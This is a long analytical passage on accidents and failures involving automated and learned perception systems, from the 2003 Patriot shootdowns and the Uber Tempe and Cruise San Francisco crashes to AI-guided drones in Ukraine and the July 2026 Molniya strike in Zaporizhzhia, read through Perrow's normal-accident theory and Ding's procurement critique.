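Laboratory tests, simulations and proofs examine a system under conditions that people chose. After a serious accident, investigators can reconstruct the sequence from the first sensor reading to the harm, including what the operators saw and what managers had decided years earlier. The best public records of accidents involving learned perception come from road vehicles. Accidents with weapons that ran on hand-written software provide a baseline.

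### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About ten days later another hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery.

Four problems combined to bring down the Tornado. The Patriot's written rules classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's equipment then requested the coded reply that identifies friendly aircraft, but received none. The battery was working largely on its own, without the data links that could have shown its crew what other units knew. Finally, the crew trusted the software's label. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide.

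The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these shootdowns in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software. He points out that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training. In Perrow's terms, the misclassification alone was an anticipated component failure. The other three problems removed checks that might have caught it, and nobody seems to have planned for all four at once.

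The F/A-18C case is a clearer example of a system accident. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Such proximity is one of Perrow's eight marks of a complex system.

### Ding's case against the normal-accident explanation

Ding argues that such accidents originate in how armed forces buy software. In "waterfall" development, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He compares this explanation with Perrow's and with the theory of high reliability organisations, which holds that some organisations run hazardous technology safely through experience, training and learning from mistakes. His evidence is three sets of accidents and one success.

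| Case | What happened | Ding's evidence about development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | An engineer had asked in vain for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | The three incidents described above | Exercises had exposed poor friend-or-foe identification, but nobody had fixed it |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The destroyer turned into a tanker's path, and ten sailors died | Designers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own specialists |
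| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The US military directed 2,627 flights during the evacuation, relying on planning software built in short cycles with its users | When the software struggled with the load, engineers fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help |

Some of this evidence is strong. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) criticised the tests of Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, partly because testers had worked on land and could not fire actual missiles. GAO staff finished their interviews by March 1988, four months before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced what people told them. Hindsight may have influenced the engineer's recollection of arguing for a better display.

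The comparison between ways of developing software is much weaker. All the accidents involved waterfall development, and the only success involved iterative development. To show that waterfall development causes accidents, Ding would also need to examine waterfall systems that ran safely and iterative ones that failed. The Kabul software is also hard to compare with the others, because people planning flights can sometimes wait hours for a repair, whereas a Patriot crew had a minute. Ding acknowledges that the airlift was a single mission and that its software failures would have had different consequences.

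His argument against Perrow depends on showing that people already knew about the faults. It works well for a Patriot failure in 1991, when a battery did not intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the software's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. Perrow would call this single fault a component failure.

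The argument is less convincing when several faults combine, because people can know about each fault without anticipating the combination. By Perrow's count, three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. Ding himself accepts that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18C shootdown best.

The Vincennes accident may also have involved a hidden interaction. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a track number that another ship had entered, then gave the airliner's old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about the old number would have seen an aircraft descending, although the airliner was climbing. Ding replies that the designers should have provided an alert when a number changed. That criticism is fair, but an interaction can be unplanned and hidden even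 if better design would have prevented it.

Ding also accepts that poor development can produce the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow describes. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since poor development explains how the danger got into the system and Perrow's theory explains how it led to an accident.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator supervised from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recorded data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) includes a timeline of the labels the car gave the woman and the paths it predicted for her.

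| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | The radar detected her; the operator had looked down 0.4 seconds earlier |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | The lidar, a laser scanner, treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | The label changed |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The label lasted long enough to give some history |
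| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and standing still, alternately | The label changed several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | The label changed |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | The label lasted |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible; the software held back braking |
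| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounded; the car planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator took the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its recent positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It made no such prediction for an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated the woman as an object with no past movement even though she had been moving across the road throughout.

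Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough to predict her path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some of this history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

Uber's car never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. But it also explains that the software could predict such a crossing if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, so this assumption may not fully explain the missing label. The classifier was probably a trained network, since developers usually trained such classifiers by 2018. If so, some of the error lay in the learned component.

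The remaining problems were in ordinary code. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the car detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The engineers added this delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car could brake up to the limits only if that would prevent the collision entirely. By then braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

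Removing the one-second delay would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores delays in the brakes. Braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. After the crash Uber raised this limit to 20, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. An engineer could have used a few lines of arithmetic to find the problem with the original limit, without knowing anything about the classifier.

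The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Engineers set it up this way because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. This removed a possible interaction between the systems, but it also removed a safeguard. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority, so that both systems could run together.

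With the Volvo's automatic braking off, the operator was the main safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Before the impact she looked down for about five seconds, and she looked up about one second before the car hit. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It seldom checked the videos of its operators, although its checks in the year before the crash had found 18 of them breaking the phone rule.

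Ding's remedy of closer contact between users and developers would probably not have been enough here. Uber's operators could use a tablet to report odd behaviour by the car. Several told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. The car's software still did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk.

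The Tempe crash involved the kind of component interaction that Perrow's theory requires. The labels kept changing and the path software discarded its history, and each problem mattered more because of the other. In Uber's simulation, software from six months later began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. But Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation cannot show how much harm this interaction did.

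The operator could not have seen the interaction, because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. But according to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, and she did not need to know about the labels to do so. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators were watching closely, but their instruments gave misleading readings. The Tempe crash as a whole therefore resembles the disasters that Perrow attributes to large, avoidable mistakes, even though the software contained a hidden interaction.

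### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Large parts of the technical analysis are redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is an independent analysis of the same material by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

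| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 before | The taxi's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider one |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her |
| 0.78 before | She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The taxi's software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact |
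| 1.78 after | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 after | It began to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 after | Mismatched wheel speeds triggered another stop |
| 8.8 after | It came to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the taxi's first impact with the woman. Koopman objects that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had responded immediately when she entered its lane. Both rely on the same calculation, which puts the last moment to order braking at 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed at exactly that moment, so the taxi would have had to react instantly. Koopman's other criticism is stronger, because the taxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan and had more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her to start slowing down.

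The dragging is more relevant to Perrow's theory. The taxi's software determined where an impact had occurred from the last known position of the object it had hit. The lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the recorded position was wrong and the software registered a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal one. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

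If either the impact location or the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which fits Leveson's argument that components can meet their specifications and still cause harm together. The accident was close to what Perrow calls a system accident, since two errors combined in a sequence that nobody seems to have planned for, and the software could not detect that a person was under the taxi.

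The system was also very tightly coupled. The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within about five seconds, and one had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for a remote assistant's approval. Waiting would have added slack at the point where people had the information the software lacked.

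An unintended interaction also limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the wheels, so their speeds no longer matched, and the software classified this as a fault in the taxi. The taxi stopped without detecting that it was dragging anyone. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

It's uncertain how much the learned component contributed to the accident. Exponent describes the software that predicted other road users' movements as a deep-learning model, and according to Koopman, the taxi accelerated towards the woman when she first crossed its lane because that model predicted she would be out of the way in time. Redactions hide much of the perception design, so it's unclear how far a trained network caused the wrong position. Exponent established that the intermittent "pedestrian" label had no effect after the impact, because a written rule treated everything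 except motor vehicles and large objects as a possible person. At Tempe, by contrast, a rule had made unstable labels more dangerous.

Cruise's best-documented organisational failures came after the accident. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with regulators on 3 October. Its representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. These failures delayed what regulators could learn from the woman's injuries, but did not cause them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says Cruise later recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles, any of which could have responded to a similar impact in the same way.

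### Where the failures lay

The table sorts the failures in four of these accidents into those of the learned component, the ordinary technology around it, and the people and organisations involved.

| Accident | Learned component | Ordinary code, maps and equipment | People and organisations | Closest category in Perrow's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado | None | Classification rule; missing identification signal | Known fault left uncorrected; isolated battery; trust in the label | Between the two: a known fault in an unplanned combination |
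| Patriot and F/A-18C | None | Radar pulses that combined into a false track | Radars operating close together | System accident |
| Tempe | Probably the changing labels | Discarded history; no allowance for crossing; braking limits; disabled backup | Inattentive operator; crew of one; weak oversight | An unplanned interaction, but avoidable mistakes dominate |
| San Francisco | Prediction before the impact; possibly the wrong position | Side-impact response; map error; immediate restart | Incomplete disclosure afterwards | System accident |

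In both road accidents, the perception software's errors became more dangerous because hand-written code relied on its output. A hand-written classifier could also have changed its labels or reported a wrong position, so these cases don't show that training made the interactions more likely. Such accidents can be prevented without replacing or retraining the network. Uber, for example, could change the rule about tracking history without knowing why the labels had changed.

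An investigation can reconstruct what a learned component did without explaining why it did so. Investigators could quote the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions and work out its effect, but the timeline gives no comparable reason why the system's classification changed from "other" to "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before impact.

We also cannot tell from these cases whether learned systems have more accidents than rule-based ones. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the labels may have changed on many of those trips without anyone being harmed. To estimate the risk, investigators would have to search the recordings of harmless trips for the same combination of changing labels and discarded history.

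### From cars to weapons

Much the same interaction as in Tempe could happen in a drone. Suppose the drone's tracker discards an object's history whenever the recogniser switches its label between "vehicle" and "other". The tracker would then treat a tractor driving up and down a field as a new object after each switch, and the drone would lose the pattern of movement that might have shown the tractor was farming. Designers can avoid this by keeping the history when the label changes.

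The San Francisco accident shows that a response designers assume is always safe can be dangerous. Pulling over was supposed to reduce the risk after a collision. A drone might similarly break off an attack and land in an empty field, but if its map is outdated, it could land beside a house while carrying a live warhead. Testers therefore need to try the safe response after other things have already gone wrong, such as when the system has a damaged sensor or the wrong position.

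Delay can have a different effect in a weapon. Uber's one-second suppression was dangerous because the car kept moving towards the woman while it waited. For a drone about to attack, a second spent checking the target usually protects people, if the drone can still break off afterwards. A Patriot battery under missile attack is more like the car, because people may die while it waits.

A drone's operator is also in a worse position than the operator in Tempe, who could have looked through the windscreen. The drone's operator may see only the infrared picture that the network is using and the network's label. If the picture is misleading, paying attention may not be enough, and the situation is more like Three Mile Island. Neither road accident involved an enemy trying to cause the mistake, and both cars were on roads that their developers had mapped.

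Investigators of a weapon accident may also have much less evidence. The cars survived with their recordings, but an attack drone destroys its computer, so its data survive only if it has already sent them by radio. Military investigations can have a narrower scope too. Ding writes that the officers who staff them tend to avoid examining the decisions of senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

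## Military trials and the combat record

Armed forces publish much less about their weapons than the NTSB published about Uber's car. Most public information about learned components in military use comes from officers' talks, manufacturers' claims and reporters who have examined wreckage. These sources describe software with very different tasks, from showing an analyst where to look to picking the object a drone will hit.

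### Two American tests from 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program at first performed well on views of a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

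If every answer had a score of about 0.9, the expected calibration error would be about 0.65 (0.9 − 0.25), more than twice the figure in the invented snow example. A rule that stopped attacks below a score of 0.8 would have let every wrong answer through.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". The angle may well have mattered, since a steeper view alone greatly reduced the accuracy of Liu's radar networks, but the test can't separate the effects of the three changes. Simpson's 25 per cent is also hard to interpret, because a program that finds one of four missiles in a picture could be scored as 25 per cent right or simply as wrong. His account is a useful example of confident failure in a military program, but it comes from a talk and includes no sample size.

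Simpson blamed the training data. Armies find it harder than carmakers to collect better data, because Russian and Chinese missiles are harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians. Developers therefore often add synthetic images, which may differ from real ones in ways nobody notices before the weapon is used.

The other account is more encouraging. In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a recent test in which software searched images and analysts then checked what it found. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his figures.

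| Who searched | Reported precision |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 44% |
| People alone | About 85% |
| Software first, then people | Over 95% |

The search took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320 because analysts no longer had to look through 700 square kilometres of imagery.

In machine learning, precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. If the software flags 100 places and 44 are real, analysts who keep all 44 must reject at least 54 of the 56 false alarms to exceed 95 per cent precision. That would be impressive but plausible with an hour to work. If 44 per cent meant the share of real targets that the software found, analysts who checked only the places it flagged could never have found more than 44 per cent of the targets. The figures therefore make most sense as precision, which doesn't measure how many targets the software missed.

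The test supports using a mediocre recogniser to direct people's attention, but not letting it attack on its own, because more than half of what it flagged was wrong. The people in the test provided slack and a second kind of judgement, both of which a drone in its final dive may lack.

### Who chooses the target

In most of the AI-guided drones that Russia and Ukraine use, an operator still chooses the target. The software takes over for the last part of the flight, often called the "last mile", and steers the drone towards that target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale by August 2026.

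It is less clear who chooses the target in some newer drones. The Hornet is an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, it can reach 200 kilometres an hour and can apparently fly itself once it is over occupied territory. A drone that flies itself may still attack only what a person has marked. At its top speed, the Hornet covers a kilometre in 18 seconds, so even an operator with a working video link would have little time to correct it.

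Sources disagree about whether Russia's V2U drone selects its own targets. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* and Just Security both report that it does. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes an analyst who describes the drone's machine vision as a means of terminal guidance, like the seeker head of a missile. Both descriptions could be right if the drone has two modes, but homing in on a marked target carries different risks from choosing one.

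The boldest claim concerns a Ukrainian test in about 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports a drone manufacturer's statement that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), still treats the test as unconfirmed, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in the story. Even if the story is true, it is poor evidence of how well the drones recognise targets, because drones told to attack everything have little need to distinguish one target from another.

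| System or test | Who chooses the target | Main basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| US Army test, 2021 | Analysts, from places the software suggests | An officer's public remarks |
| "Last mile" drones on both sides | The operator; software then steers | Widespread reporting |
| Hornet | Unclear | Press reports |
| V2U | Possibly the software | Ukrainian reports that conflict |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut | The software, within an order to destroy everything | The manufacturer |
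| Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People choose the site; software reportedly chooses the object | Ukrainian officials and experts |

### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies gives the best-known figures for machine guidance in the final approach, with success rates of 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, gives a different baseline for first-person-view drones, which an operator flies using a video feed.

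| Source | Hit rate without machine guidance | Hit rate with it | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% | Falls from 5–10 to about 1.3–1.4 |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Falls from 2–3.3 to about 1.3 |

Bondar and Kirichenko roughly agree on how well guided drones perform but not on how much the guidance adds. Bondar's figures imply a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, and Kirichenko's a 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement. The 80 per cent figure also appears as a forecast in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, which reports that new drones could reach it "if successful".

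A hit rate depends heavily on which flights it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Forty crash or lose contact before the final approach, and the software guides the other 60, of which 48 hit. The hit rate is 80 per cent of approaches but only 48 per cent of launches. Comparing the first figure with a human pilot's hits per launch would exaggerate the software's benefit. Units may also save the guided drones for clear weather or for targets that stand out from the background, which could also raise the hit rate.

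Even so, a large improvement is believable, because machine guidance makes drones less dependent on radio. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew first-person-view drones in Ukraine for six months, found them "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming", according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Drones far from the operator also lose the signal when they fly too low. If the software can finish the attack alone, a drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres is no longer wasted.

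This advantage comes from steering without a link, and a conventional tracking formula might provide much of it. The hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. If an operator marks a tractor and the drone hits it, the attack counts as a success. High hit rates are therefore good evidence that guided drones reach the targets operators mark, but they provide almost none about how often a learned recogniser would choose the wrong target by itself.

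Better guidance can also make the weapon more tightly coupled. A drone that fails when it loses contact with its operator often crashes harmlessly, but one that keeps flying will act on any mistake the operator made, and nobody can stop it.

### How common autonomous choice is

Assessments from 2025 were sceptical about the use of AI in combat. After the attack on Russian airfields that June, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, which had found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. In Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said her military contacts had told her "we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars".

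Part of that scepticism is now out of date. By July 2026 Trench Art described autonomous attack drones pummelling Russian supply lines. But "autonomous" can refer to steering or to selecting targets, and there is much weaker evidence that drones are widely selecting their own targets. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya", utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that summer that autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Meduza adds that Ukraine is testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that no deaths from those attacks had been reported.

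President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

The best-documented case of software reportedly choosing what to hit involves a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of plywood, aluminium tube and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosives and has a range of 30 to 60 kilometres. On 1 July Beskrestnov reported an attack by a Molniya that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He later said Russia was using such drones on a large scale in the city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

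On 6 July a Molniya flying towards a gas station in the city hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that day, so at least one victim evidently died later.

The main investigation is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team told Kramer they had concluded from several findings that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, they said, software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks".

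| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody was flying the drone by radio | A drone on a preset route doesn't need an antenna either |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer | The drone could run a neural network on board | The same computer can steer a weapon to a target that a person chose |
| Terrain images in the computer's memory | The drone could navigate by landmarks | Navigation is separate from choosing a target |
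| Code listing types of target, such as propane tanks | The drone could recognise and choose an object | Whether it had done so before it hit the wall |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explicitly makes the point about the antenna. The computer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The code is the only finding that directly concerns target choice, and officials described it to reporters.

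Reporters could verify only part of this themselves. They photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the pictures showed. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Findings from one wreck also may not apply to another, because drones of the same type may differ inside. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that Ukrainians recovered an autonomous Molniya with a different circuit board, the FlyCore FC-202.

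Bondar told Kramer that the attack "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, and Rzeczpospolita adds the condition that the findings hold up. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, is less cautious. It calls the attack one of the first confirmed cases and states that the drone "struck a gas station", when it had hit a wall. Anyone using the database to count incidents would wrongly record that the drone reached its target. Nearly all these reports rely on the Times and so do not independently confirm its account.

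### Misrecognition, steering failure or use as intended

The drone may have hit the wall because its recogniser made a mistake, such as taking a water heater or a shadow on the building for a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the weapon had been "trained in virtual reality", and real buildings may look different from simulated ones. The published findings don't identify the object the software had selected in the drone's last seconds.

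Most descriptions of the crash suggest a steering failure instead. Kramer writes that the drone crashed as it tried to navigate towards the station, and The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building. According to Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*, it caught a wall while manoeuvring beside a residential building. But witnesses on the ground could not see what the drone was aiming at, and a drone that turned towards a false target on the wall would look much the same as one that failed to get past the wall.

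Geometry narrows the possibilities a little. If the camera could see the tank, nothing blocked the straight line between them, and a drone that followed this line exactly would have missed the building. Suppose a building 10 metres high stands 40 metres in front of the tank. On a dive at 15 degrees, the line passes over the front edge of the roof at a height of 40 × tan 15° = 10.7 metres, so a gust or a slow turn that put the drone one metre below the line would make it hit the wall. At 12 degrees, the line would meet the wall at 8.5 metres, so the camera could not have seen the tank. The drone would still have been following its route, perhaps with a small error in matching the terrain images, and the recogniser would have had no part in the crash.

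The fault could also lie in how the components interacted. If the recogniser switched from one tank to another late in the dive, the drone might have needed a sharper turn than it could make. Each part might then have worked as designed, as in the accidents Leveson describes. A broken control surface or gunfire damage could have caused the same crash without any software error.

None of these technical explanations accounts for why a drone was attacking a gas station. Novyny.LIVE's *У Запоріжжі розробили проєкт захисту АЗС від атак РФ* reports that Russian attacks damaged or destroyed dozens of gas stations in the Zaporizhzhia region in June, and quotes a regional spokesman as saying the strikes were often aimed at the whole site. Russia was also attacking gas stations with drones flown by people. Beskrestnov had already warned station owners near the border about radio-controlled drones,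 according to RegioNews' *Флеш попередив власників АЗС на прикордонні про нову тактику ударів ворожих FPV*.

If the drone's recognition and steering had worked perfectly, its explosives would have gone off at a propane tank in a city and might have killed more people. In that sense, the danger to civilians came from the choice of target, not the software. By UNIDIR's definition, the strike might not count as an accident even if the drone malfunctioned, because the attack was deliberate. The deliberate attack explains the danger at the station and a technical failure could explain the explosion at the wall, so both explanations can be true.

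The strike therefore can't serve as an example of a system accident caused by a trained network. It does show fairly convincingly that Russia was experimenting with onboard target selection, and that a drone involved in those experiments probably killed three people.

### Logs, harmless flights and investigations

A log of the drone's last seconds could settle much of this if it recorded each camera frame, the object selected, its score, the estimated position and the steering commands. If the software had selected an object on the wall, that would indicate misrecognition. Selecting an object at the station would point towards a steering fault. If it had selected nothing, investigators would look at the route and the terrain matching. The findings reported in the press cover what the drone carried but not what it computed. The explosion can destroy such a log, as with other attack drones,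 and these drones send no copy by radio.

The public accounts also lack a count of harmless flights. The nearest figure comes from General Cherry, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія"* reports that the company cited a military estimate that Russia launches up to ten of the new Molniyas on average, at different times of day. If that means ten a day, it is about 300 a month. One fatal crash into a wall among 300 flights would suggest a lower failure rate than one among 30. But an unknown number of other drones may have hit the wrong object without killing anyone, and reporters would have had little reason to investigate those crashes.

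The surviving hardware is also a biased sample. Suppose 80 of 100 drones reach their target and 5 per cent of these fail to explode, while the other 20 miss, often landing on soft ground, and 40 per cent of these fail to explode. Investigators would recover 4 drones that reached their target and 8 that missed, so misses would make up two-thirds of the recovered drones but only a fifth of all the drones. Published video of attacks has the opposite bias, because units and manufacturers have good reasons to release their hits and withhold their failures.

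Secrecy adds to both problems. Beskrestnov said the military would work out its response to the new Molniyas without publicity, which is sensible in a war but keeps useful findings from outsiders. Ukrainian experts could read the computer from the July strike only because it wasn't encrypted, and Russia can encrypt future ones.

Ukraine could still test one explanation, misrecognition, without a log. Experts with a working copy of the drone's network could run it on pictures of the wall and the gas station taken along the probable flight path. If the network repeatedly labelled part of the wall as a propane tank, misrecognition would become much more likely. The copy would need the same weights as the network in the drone that crashed, which is uncertain if Russian developers retrain between attacks, as Ukrainian developers do. For the test to be useful to others, the experts would also have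 to publish the pictures, the scores and the software version.
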